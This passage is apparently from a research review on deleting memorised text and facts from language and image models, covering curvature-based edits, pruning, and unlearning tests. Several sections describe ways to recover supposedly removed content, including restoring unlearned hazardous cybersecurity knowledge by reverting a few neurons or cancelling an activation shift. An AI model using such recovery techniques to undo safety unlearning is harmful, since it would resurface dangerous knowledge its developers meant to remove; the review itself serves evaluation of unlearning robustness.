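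The SVD edit would make a good comparison, since it suppressed recitation about as well and mostly changed layer 21. But the published benchmark scores cover only the curvature edit and BSN.

The text used to estimate curvature must also affect which skills survive the edit, since the choice of examples for the Fisher matrix affected what the top directions kept in Bernstein and colleagues' image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues do not say how much arithmetic was in the text used for the OLMo 2 edit. More arithmetic would raise the curvature of the directions that arithmetic uses. To test the effect, one could add sums to the sample, recompute the curvature and edit the model again. If the model then kept its arithmetic and still failed to recite memorised text, the original drop in arithmetic would be largely a result of the sample.

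#### What BSN adds

BSN stopped most recitation of the pretraining passages, while scores fell by less than 3 points on PopQA and by 6.5 points on GSM8K. Suppressing a given set of recitations therefore doesn't have to do much damage to a model's factual recall or arithmetic. This is a reason to prefer BSN when the goal is to stop a model from reciting certain known passages.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the curvature edit, because BSN left most of the memorised quotes intact. A method that removed as much recitation as the curvature edit might do similar damage to facts. BSN also did very badly on one test, the factual relations, where the published scores are 74.855 for the unedited model, 64.390 for the curvature edit and 0.268 for BSN. Unless the last number is a misprint, it is a very large drop, whether it means 26.8% or 0.268%. Such a drop would be hard to reconcile with BSN's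 good scores on TriviaQA and PopQA. It may have occurred because the edited model repeats a single word on certain prompts, rather than because it lost facts.

### Writing into flat directions

Two methods from 2026 add skills and facts to a model by restricting new learning to low-curvature directions. This suggests that these flat directions can hold general skills as well as memorised text.

*CrispEdit* estimates curvature with K-FAC on Wikipedia text and then trains the model on new facts, removing the high-curvature part of every update. In one experiment it added 3,000 facts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct through the down projections of five MLP layers:

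| Model | New facts | New facts, reworded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 1.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| *CrispEdit* | 80.5% | 69.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

The edited model also answered most of the reworded questions, so it had learned more than a fixed string. It scored lower, at 57.4%, without a prompt that set up the question-and-answer format, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 58.0% to 55.0%. But it kept its arithmetic ability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts cut the score on GSM8K, a test of maths word problems, by almost a third.

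*CurvDelta* trains a whole skill this way. Training on 100,000 mathematics examples raised Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K from 0% to 58.4%, close to the 59.3% from ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain probably came from learning the expected form of answer, but the test problems were new, so the flat directions now held something that generalised. Training on code similarly raised the score on a programming test from 1.8% to 39.6%.

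Although the mathematics training used directions estimated to be flat, it lowered Llama-2-7B's TriviaQA score from 64.4% to 58.7%. The score fell further with *CrispEdit*, to 51.0%, and with ordinary fine-tuning, to 44.9%. The curvature estimate used only 256 samples of web text, which can have contained hardly any of the facts in TriviaQA, so it did little to protect them. This supports the view that rare facts depend on directions that look flat on general text.

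Writing in flat directions does little harm, yet deleting them reduces a model's arithmetic performance by a third. One reason is that deletion moves the weights by the full size of every component it removes, while training can make small changes and stop. By the ½λc² rule, a change a tenth as large raises the loss by only a hundredth as much. Training also leaves the existing components in place and adds to them. The two results are compatible if flat directions already contain useful but seldom-needed material and also have room for more.

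*CurvDelta* can also train a model to forget. On a model that had memorised a set of books, it cut verbatim recall from 99.7% to 11.6%, slightly below the 14.2% of a model retrained without the books. The score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 69.1% to 55.8%, compared with 68.6% for the retrained model. In a separate test on invented authors, updates in flat directions produced more forgetting than updates in sharp or random directions, and preserved the model's other abilities better. Editing flat directions is therefore a good way to remove targeted memories, but it also removes some other knowledge.

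### Rare features survive ordinary pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that the features a model uses rarely survive ordinary pruning better than those it uses often, which is the opposite of what the results on factual relations might suggest. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one on the original model and one on the pruned model, and counted a feature as surviving if the second dictionary contained a close match.

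After the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights were deleted, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most common fifth did. Rarer features survived better in nearly all of the 17 conditions tested, which covered three models and two pruning methods. The proposed explanation is that common features share heavily used weights, so pruning disturbs many of them together, while rare features depend on weights that fewer features use.

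This does not directly contradict the curvature results. Ordinary pruning removes weights that are small, or small relative to their inputs, while the curvature edit removes flat directions, which matter little on average. A rare feature could rely on a few large weights in a flat direction, in which case it would survive pruning but not the curvature edit.

The survival rates may also partly reflect the dictionaries' random starting points. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, whereas dictionaries for the original and lightly pruned models shared 50% to 80%. The comparisons between models appear to have used the same starting point for both dictionaries. If so, a rarely active feature would get few updates, stay near its starting point in both dictionaries, and match for that reason alone. Repeating the comparisons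 with different starting points would test this.

Survival did not predict importance either. When Borobia and colleagues switched off single features, the ones with close matches changed the model's predictions as much as the ones without, to within 1.2%. The pruned Gemma model also performed poorly, with a perplexity of 333 compared with 64 before pruning. A rare feature can evidently keep its direction in a model that no longer works well, so the survival of rare features is weak evidence that rare abilities survive pruning.

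### A reasoning core without the facts

Bernstein and colleagues think their results support the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which can reason but lack particular knowledge, an idea close to Karpathy's cognitive core. The edited OLMo 2 is not such a model, because it still knows most of what it knew, is worse at arithmetic, and has as many weights as before. A calculator could make up for the lost arithmetic and a search engine for the lost facts, but the edit does not reduce the compute needed to run the model.

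Merullo and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could train smaller models that specialise in reasoning. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

Their explanation comes from a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task times how much of that task it explains, and the model keeps the features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each explain amounts in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The top five features for the common task then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the best feature for the rare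 task has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore uses all four on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, even with unlimited data.

Average curvature ranks directions in much the same way, so shrinking a model and applying the curvature edit would both tend to discard what is rare, including some ways of reasoning. Neither method has a way to keep an unusual proof technique while dropping facts about an obscure chief executive.

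The same theory suggests a way out, which is to change the data. If facts did not compete for room in the model, rare skills would have a better chance. Several recent designs move facts elsewhere from the start of training:

- *Co-LMLM* (2026) places factual passages in an external index during pretraining, and the model learns when to look them up.
- *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) keeps common knowledge and reasoning in a small main model and puts rarer knowledge in a separate bank of parameters. A version with 160 million main parameters and 4.6 billion memory parameters needed less than 1.7 times the computation of training the small model alone.

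If a model keeps facts in a separate store, removing one can mean deleting an entry, which is much simpler than looking for it among flat directions. But the separation is incomplete. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested a model trained with an external memory throughout and found that most of its factual recall depended on that memory, while a minority of the facts remained in the main network.

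Some evidence suggests that reasoning does not need a large stock of facts. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, with much less factual training than large models get. The curvature edit reduced OLMo 2's performance on both facts and arithmetic, but this model learned arithmetic with relatively little factual knowledge. It has no external store of facts yet, so it is a candidate for a reasoning core but does not test the complete design.

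Reasoning and recall also help each other. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning let them retrieve facts they could hardly ever produce without it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones. Most of the gain came from the model recalling related facts first, which made the right answer easier to find. A reasoning core without those related facts would have fewer cues to work from, so it might have to look up much more than the one missing answer.

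## Whether deleted content is gone or only harder to reach

Some models can state certain facts only after step-by-step reasoning, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. The same caution applies to OLMo 2 7B, which recited almost none of its memorised pretraining passages after the curvature edit. The edit may have removed the information needed to write them, or the information may still be in the weights but no longer reachable with the usual prompt.

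One way to define the difference is to compare the edited model with one that never saw the passage. The passage is gone if the edited model needs as much training to reproduce it as the other model does. If it needs much less, part of the passage survived. Training a second 7-billion-parameter model for every passage is far too expensive, so researchers instead look for what remains by changing the prompt, training the edited model a little further, or examining its activations.

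How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers may be content to block a passage, as long as users don't find a way around the block. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to recover the passage by retraining the model or altering its activations.

The curvature edit deletes some information, because the components it sets to zero cannot be recovered from the edited model alone. But it changes only six matrices in three of the model's 32 layers, and the rest of the network may hold enough information to reconstruct the memorised text.

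### Changing the prompt

Merullo and colleagues ran one test of this kind, taken from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024). It shifts the position of the prefix, so the prompt differs from the one in the original test. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the training text. The last two rows are Huang, Yang and Potts's results for older methods. Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the chosen passages, and sparse fine-tuning retrains only a small share of the weights.

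| Method | Original prefix | Shifted prefix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature edit | 6.6 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| BSN | 4.6 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| SVD | 6.3 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 1.8 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 1.6 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the three newer methods are more robust because matches grew by 5 to 7 tokens with these methods and by 13 to 16 with the older ones. But matches doubled with the newer methods, which is a slightly larger relative increase than with the older ones. The comparison is rough because the figures for the older methods come from a separate study.

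The spread of the results suggests that the shifted prompts rarely recovered whole passages after the curvature edit. If they had recovered some passages completely and left the others unchanged, about 16% of the passages would have had to go from a short match to all 48 tokens to account for the average gain. The standard deviation would then have risen from 8.6 to about 17. If the published spreads are standard deviations, it rose only to 9.3, so many passages must have gained a few tokens each. For BSN the spread rose from 10.5 to 14.4, so more passages could have been recovered completely.

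Some of the increase may not come from memory. Merullo and colleagues do not say how they combined the several attempts per passage. If the shifted score is the best of those attempts, it would be higher than the score for a single prompt anyway.

Rewording questions can also bring back facts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a controlled study of models that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten specific information. The researchers recovered it by asking different questions and using strategic prompts, succeeding in up to 84.3% of tests according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

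Another gap in the evidence is that all the recitation scores for the curvature edit use greedy decoding. Some passages that seem to have disappeared from OLMo 2 might come back if one sampled many outputs, as with Llama 1 13B and *The Great Gatsby*.

### Pruned image models

A much harder test exists for text-to-image models. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, applied it to two pruning methods that try to delete the weights responsible for a memorised image:

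- NeMo examines the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. It looks for neurons with unusually high activation on the memorised prompt, checks how much each one affects the copying, and deletes all the weights of those that matter.
- Wanda scores single weights in the feed-forward layers by multiplying the size of the weight by the size of the activations it receives. It compares the scores for the memorised prompt with those for an empty prompt, and in the main experiments it deletes the top 1%.

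Both methods start from a single prompt per image. Stable Diffusion converts a prompt into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, before it draws anything. Kowalczuk and colleagues skipped the words and adjusted the embedding directly, in 50 small steps, to make the pruned model produce the memorised image. They counted an image as memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures was a close copy. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

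| Images and pruning | Copied from the original prompt | Copied from an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, no pruning | 98% | – |
| Memorised, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

The search uses the target image, so it could write the image into the embedding instead of finding it in the weights. However, fifty steps almost never produced a copy of an image that the model had not memorised (last row), and doing so reliably took more than 500, but after NeMo a single step recovered 73% of the memorised images. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar, with recovery rates of 100% after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

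The adjusted embeddings did not need to resemble the original prompt either. Kowalczuk and colleagues started from 100 random embeddings, and every search ended in a copy of the same image. The embeddings stayed far apart, so blocking the known prompt had removed only one of a great many inputs that produce the image.

The two methods also find the relevant weights in different places. NeMo found some in only four of the seven layers it examined, with most of them in the first, while Wanda flagged weights in every layer it examined. This is partly because the methods examine different kinds of layer. A fairer comparison is to run the same method on different embeddings that trigger the same image. When Wanda was run this way, the sets of weights it chose overlapped by less than 60% in most layers, so it is hard to claim that any one set stores the image.

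Pruning more heavily did not solve the problem. Deleting 10% of the weights with Wanda stopped the memorised images from coming back but made the model much worse at generating other images. NeMo still failed after repeated rounds of pruning.

#### Retraining all the weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they retrained the whole model. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that triggered a memorised image and trained the model to respond with similar pictures that were not copies. They mixed in ordinary training images to preserve the model's general ability. After five passes through the data, the search could recover only 2% of the memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a standard measure of image quality improved slightly. SISS, an existing method for making diffusion models unlearn single images, left 39% recoverable. Retraining only small add-on matrices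 (LoRA adapters) did not work.

The test somewhat favours the new method, because it used the same kind of search that the retrained model was trained against. A different search might recover more of the deleted content. Still, the pruned models failed badly and the retrained one passed.

No one appears to have published an equivalent search for a language model after the curvature edit. Such a search would need the same kind of control, because a freely adjusted embedding could also encode a short text the model has never seen.

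### Further training

If a block is shallow, a little more training may remove it. But training on the deleted content would teach it to the model again, whether or not any of it had survived. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger describes a test he developed with Aghyad Deeb that avoids this problem. They take a set of unrelated facts that a method should have removed, train the model on some of them, and test it on the others.

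The test works only if the facts are unrelated. Training a model on the birthdays of 80 people gives it no information about the birthdays of 20 others. If it then gets those 20 right too, the information must already have been in the model, and the training only restored its ability or tendency to answer. Deeb and Roger (2024) restored accuracy on the facts left out of this retraining to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning.

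*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the paper's authors explains that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the structure behind an ability stays in place. When training resumes, reconnecting that structure to the output takes a much smaller change than rebuilding the ability. The paper's remedy is distillation, which trains another model on the outputs of the edited one. The new model learns the edited behaviour without inheriting the old weights.

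*Erase or Hide?* (2026) reports that common unlearning methods create neurons that suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. The paper calls these "spurious unlearning neurons". Much of the knowledge returns when someone retrains the model. The paper's own method penalises this kind of suppression during unlearning, and it withstood retraining better than the alternatives in two tests.

The curvature edit has less opportunity to fail in this way because it does no training against particular passages, so nothing in the procedure rewards suppressing a passage that is still stored. BSN, by contrast, chooses which weights to delete by how much the loss on memorised passages rises. A deletion could raise that loss by upsetting the balance between other weights while leaving the memory intact.

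Both methods could still leave information elsewhere in the network. In Maini and colleagues' layer-resetting experiment, the wrong labels usually came back after retraining, even though resetting a whole layer is far more drastic than deleting its flat components.

Merullo and colleagues "make no claims about fully removing memories from models". Citing Lee and colleagues, they think memorised data will probably resurface if a model edited with their method is trained further, but they do not report testing this.

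### Looking inside the model

Information can be present in a network's activations even when the output doesn't show it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers delete a class or only suppress it. They trained sparse autoencoders to find internal features specific to the supposedly removed class, then adjusted those features while the network ran. If the network could recognise the class again, the method had only suppressed it. This was true of most of the 12 methods.

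*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) similarly argues that most unlearning methods for language models adjust only the outputs, citing studies from 2025 in which probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) found leftover knowledge. Probe results need careful interpretation, though, because a probe is trained on labelled examples and may learn some of the answer from them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by studying two-layer networks trained on logical formulas, where researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. We may not learn much about language models from networks that small.

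#### Unlearned models that still rank the right answer first

The broadest recent test on language models is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and they conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. A report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives many of the figures.

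The usual test for this kind of forgetting is a multiple-choice question with four options, where the model picks a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also ran a test without the letters, comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

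Guessing would put the right answer first about 25% of the time, so this is well above chance. But a model that had never read about cybersecurity could also beat 25% by using general knowledge and hints in the wording, so a model trained without that material would be a better baseline.

The deletion methods hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal calculations, and the methods that looked most successful in the multiple-choice test worked this way. In other models, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppressed it.

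In further experiments, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour put some correct answers back in first place in several models. Two of the methods had reduced the share of questions with the right answer ranked first to between 32% and 47%. Shone and Dunlap raised it to between 72% and 84% by cancelling a single shared shift in the activations. The ranking test had suggested that these models forgot more than most, so even failing that test does not prove that the content was removed.

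It would also be surprising if a few dozen neurons were enough to delete a whole field of knowledge. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

A simple version of the ranking test would work for memorised passages. One could supply the correct text up to each position and check whether the edited model still predicts the next token, so that one wrong token would not affect later predictions. If the edited OLMo 2 got 45 of 48 tokens right this way, most of the passage would still be in the model, even though the strict score would be zero. Merullo and colleagues selected their passages with this kind of check but do not report repeating it after the edit.

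### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model can fail to recall facts it has stored even if nobody has edited it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. A model counted as having stored, or "encoded", a fact if more than half of its answers to either task were correct. They then asked about the same fact without the surrounding text, in two directions and two wordings. For example, they could ask where Oasis played their first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to get all four versions right more than half the time.

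GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

These definitions make the gap between storage and recall look wide. A fact counts as stored after one success but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so a model that answers in only one direction doesn't count as knowing it. The original text, 116 words long on average, may also help a model guess an answer it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

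The comparison between common and rare facts is less open to this objection, because it applies the same rules to both. For the strongest models, the difference in storage was only a few percentage points, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. In a multiple-choice test, models also recognised the answers to reversed questions as accurately as the answers to direct ones, even when they could not produce them.

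After the curvature edit, OLMo 2 kept most of the common facts but lost most of its ability to name companies' chief executives. The edit may have erased these rarer facts, or it may have weakened recall that was already fragile. Calderon and colleagues' storage test could help distinguish the two by giving the edited model an article up to the chief executive's name and checking whether it can continue. However, OLMo 2 7B is much smaller than the frontier models and may never have stored as many rare facts.

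### Tests of the curvature edit

Most of these tests have no published result for the curvature edit on a language model:

| Test | Result for OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|
| Original prefix, greedy decoding | 3.4% of passages recited exactly |
| Shifted prefix | Average match of 13.3 tokens |
| Many sampled outputs | None reported |
| Search for an embedding that recovers the passage | None reported |
| Training on other memorised passages | None reported |
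| Next-token predictions with the correct text supplied | None reported |
| Search for the passage in the activations | None reported |

The most informative of the missing tests would be to train the edited model on half of the memorised passages and test it on the other half, which needs little new material. At OLMo 2 7B's original perplexity of 19, a 48-token suffix carries about 200 bits of information, which training on unrelated passages cannot supply. If the model reproduced the untaught passages word for word, the information must have survived the edit. The test should exclude predictable passages, such as the run of evenly spaced numbers among the published samples, because a model could work them out.

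The test would be even cleaner on the image classifier, because its wrong labels are random choices from 1,000 classes, so learning half of them doesn't help with the rest. The edited network still gives 3.5% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. If training on half of the wrong labels raised that figure substantially for the other half, that would mean the edit had hidden the labels rather than removed them.

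## What a successful deletion says about where content is stored

If deleting some weights stops a model from reciting a passage, it is natural to conclude that those weights stored the passage. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The deletion removed the text itself, not something the model needs in order to reach it.
- No other deletion would have had the same effect. Otherwise the same reasoning would give the passage several locations.
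- The deletion affected this passage and little else. Otherwise it hit something that many passages share.

All three often fail.

### Needed for recall, but not where the text is

To recite a passage, a model has to recognise the prefix, retrieve the right tokens and turn them into predictions, and breaking any one of these steps stops the recitation. Suppose the score of a memorised token is k × c, where k measures how well the prefix matches and c is the stored support for the token. Setting either k or c to zero makes the score zero, so we can't tell from the output which one was removed. Eichin and colleagues stopped most recitation in Pythia-1B by deleting one attention head, which probably corresponds to k.

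Agreement between two localisation methods does not show that either has found where content is stored. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) selects a small set of attention heads in image generators and reports that they contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo flags, or 77% in layers 0 to 3. But a search over text embeddings recovered nearly all the memorised images after NeMo's pruning, so both methods may have found the same route to the image rather than the place where it is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such comparisons circular because they measure agreement without testing whether either method is right.

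Causal tracing, a method for locating facts, has a similar weakness. It runs a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicts the answer. It restores the original activations at one layer and position and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Editing methods based on causal tracing change the layers where restoration recovers the most probability, usually early to middle ones.

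Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers that causal tracing selects are also the best layers to edit. According to *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024), they found no relation between the layers selected and the success of an edit. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study with a similar result for unlearning. One likely reason is that tracing shows where information passes on its way to the output, while an edit can override the old answer at many points along that path. A successful edit or deletion in one layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

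### Different deletions with the same effect

A successful deletion may not show where a passage was stored. In OLMo 2 7B, the curvature edit and the SVD edit changed different layers, yet each left the model reciting about 3% of the same set of passages. The two sets of layers can't each have held a complete copy of most of these passages, because deleting one copy would have left the other. More plausibly, recitation needed both sets of weights.

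A sum with a threshold would behave this way. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the score of the memorised token, and the runner-up has a score of 8.5. Deleting any one component leaves a score of 9, so the model still recites the token, and testing the components one at a time would find nothing. Deleting any two leaves a score of 8, and the model no longer recites it. Each of the 45 possible pairs could therefore be mistaken for the place where the memory is stored, although deleting it leaves four-fifths of the token's score intact.

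Facts may be spread out in a similar way, which would explain why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

Two deletions can also share almost no neurons. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to delete as many MLP neurons as possible from a small mathematics model without lowering its scores on differential equations by more than a tiny amount. The agent did this three times from scratch. One run deleted 37,632 of the 250,880 neurons, mostly in late layers, and another deleted 31,360, mostly in early layers. The two lists shared 86 neurons, whereas two random lists of the same lengths would share about 4,700. The Jaccard index of the two deletions, the number of shared neurons divided by the number on at least one list, was 0.00125.

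The scores measured how closely an answer's notation matched a reference, but the two pruned models also remained nearly as accurate as the original. On the problems used during the search, they solved 84% and 86% of the second-order equations, compared with 88% before pruning. Deleting only 5% of the neurons at random cut accuracy to 48%. The agent's choice of neurons therefore mattered, although it was far from the only one that worked.

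These deletions preserve a skill instead of removing a memory, so they test the converse inference, that whatever remains after a harmless deletion must contain the skill. Applying that inference to these two runs gives two answers that differ on 68,820 neurons, or 27% of the total.

A selection method can also leave out other neurons that carry the same signal. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined small sets of neurons and found that their activity did predict when a model would make something up, and that suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But the selection method penalises long lists, so when several neurons carry the same signal, it tends to keep one and drop the rest. The selected neurons were representatives of larger groups, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

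### Planting a sentence in known weights

Testing a localisation method directly requires knowing where a memory is stored. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) therefore inserted memories at known locations. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models with older training data. For each sentence, they randomly chose 0.1% or 1% of a model's MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then counted how many of these neurons each of five localisation methods found.

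The most successful method, Hard Concrete, comes from pruning. It learns a gate for each neuron and closes as many gates as it can while the model still reproduces the sentence. When Chang and colleagues used 0.1% of the neurons to store the sentence and had each method select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the storage neurons in three of the four models. A random selection would have found 0.5% of them on average. However, at least four out of five neurons that Hard Concrete selected were wrong, because the selection was five times larger than the set of storage neurons.

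Chang and colleagues concede that some of the neurons they trained may not help the model recite the sentence, in which case a method that misses them has not made a real error. A bigger limitation is that the experimenters themselves confined the sentence to a few neurons. The test shows that some methods can find a sentence stored this way, but not that models normally store text this way.

### Deleting naturally memorised text

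For their other benchmark, Chang and colleagues used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. They zeroed the neurons that a method had picked for one passage, gave the model the correct text up to each position, and checked whether it still predicted the next token. They also checked the other memorised passages and some random text. These are the average changes in Pythia-6.9B after zeroing 0.5% of the neurons:

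| Method | Accuracy on the target passage | Accuracy on other memorised passages | Perplexity on random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | +0.52 |
| Slimming (also from pruning) | −48.7 points | −11.3 points | +0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | +0.37 |
| Activation strength | −26.8 points | −8.1 points | +0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | +0.02 |

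All four methods pick neurons that matter much more for the target than random neurons do, but these neurons are not specific to the target. If a model has memorised at least four other passages of similar length, deleting the neurons that Hard Concrete picks removes more memorised tokens from those passages in total than from the target. The side effects were smaller in GPT2-XL, where the other passages lost 4.8 points and the target lost 57.1.

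Longer lists of neurons were less specific to the target passage. When Hard Concrete's list for Pythia-6.9B grew from 0.1% to 0.5% of the neurons, the loss on the target nearly doubled, from 29.2 to 57.7 points, while the loss on other passages nearly quadrupled, from 3.8 to 14.7.

Deletion also tended to damage related passages. In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way. Either Hard Concrete selects neurons that the target passage doesn't particularly need, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. In the second case, no method could find a set of neurons used for only one passage. The planted sentences can't show which explanation is right, because Chang and colleagues put each one in a separate copy of the model.

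Wei and colleagues found a similar lack of specificity in their Hubble models, where they planted text in the training data rather than in chosen weights. They took biographies and book passages that the 8-billion-parameter model had seen 256 times each, and tried to make it forget half of them. All three unlearning methods also damaged its performance on the other half. The two halves came from the same sources and were equally frequent, so the methods must have affected something the model uses for both. Wei and colleagues suggest testing whether particular weights hold the random details in the biographies, but leave this to future work.

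### Forgetting without finding the right weights

Boglioni and colleagues built a test with many memories in known locations. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The task was to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

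Precision here is how often a random weight from the planted set showed more sign of the edit than a random weight from outside it. A method that changes weights regardless of location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A comparison method that could change only the planted weights scored 0.915, as expected.

SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method, even though it hardly changed the weights that the experimenters knew had learned them. SimNPO adjusts weights through further training and does not delete them, but the result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a successful edit shows where content is stored.

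Precision seemed to make the forgetting last longer in some cases. Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on the details of other people the models had memorised, then prompted them up to 200 times for the details they were supposed to have forgotten. Models edited with the comparison method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well for phone and driving licence numbers. The comparison method also uses a different training objective from SimNPO, so precision may not explain the whole difference for email addresses.

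These results also depend on an artificial arrangement. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such confined places, in which case there may be no small set of weights to find. They suggest that confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training may be better than looking for it afterwards.

### Early layers, late layers or no particular layer

Researchers also disagree about which layers hold memorised content. Many studies of image classifiers pointed to the late layers, but Maini and colleagues found that no particular layer was responsible. In their review, Dankers and Titov list studies of facts in language models that variously point to low, middle and final layers. For verbatim text, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), by Stoehr and colleagues, points to low layers in a model with 125 million parameters.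 Merullo and colleagues applied the curvature edit to later layers, 23 to 25 of 32.

Some of this disagreement may come from unreliable methods. Dankers and Titov tested four of them on 12-layer language models in which learning a task with wrong labels could change only two layers. Swapping layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels was very accurate, and so was resetting and retraining layers, as Maini and colleagues had done. Gradient sizes and probes were less accurate, ranking a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Stoehr and colleagues based their case for low layers partly on the larger gradients there.

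When Dankers and Titov let all the layers learn the wrong labels, memorisation spread through the network. For most combinations of model and task, changing any single layer reversed less than 15% of the memorisation that changing all twelve reversed. In two tasks they examined closely, complete reversal required changing seven to ten layers.

Early layers still mattered more than late ones, but this has more to do with timing than with storage. As a mislabelled example passed through the network, its activations moved gradually from the true class towards the wrong one. Replacing the lower six layers prevented this in every task, while replacing the upper six usually came too late. The layers where memorisation is easiest to interrupt therefore don't necessarily hold most of the memorised content. Later layers also contributed more to memorising wrong labels on tasks where the model generalised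 better.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that studies also disagree because they mix different kinds of memorised text. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages by the attention patterns the passages produce in Pythia models. The patterns differed between passages that the model could largely guess from the prefix, such as repetitive text, and passages it had to recall. The most informative patterns were in the low layers for guessable passages, peaking at layer 6 of Pythia-12B, and in the last layers for recalled ones. Many of the passages that Stoehr and colleagues used may be guessable, because more than half are code, which has a regular syntax.

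This is indirect evidence, since Dentan and colleagues did not delete anything and looked only at attention. But they also found that text the model had not memorised depended more on the middle layers. That would explain why Menta and colleagues, in 2025, could reduce recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers without much loss of general performance.

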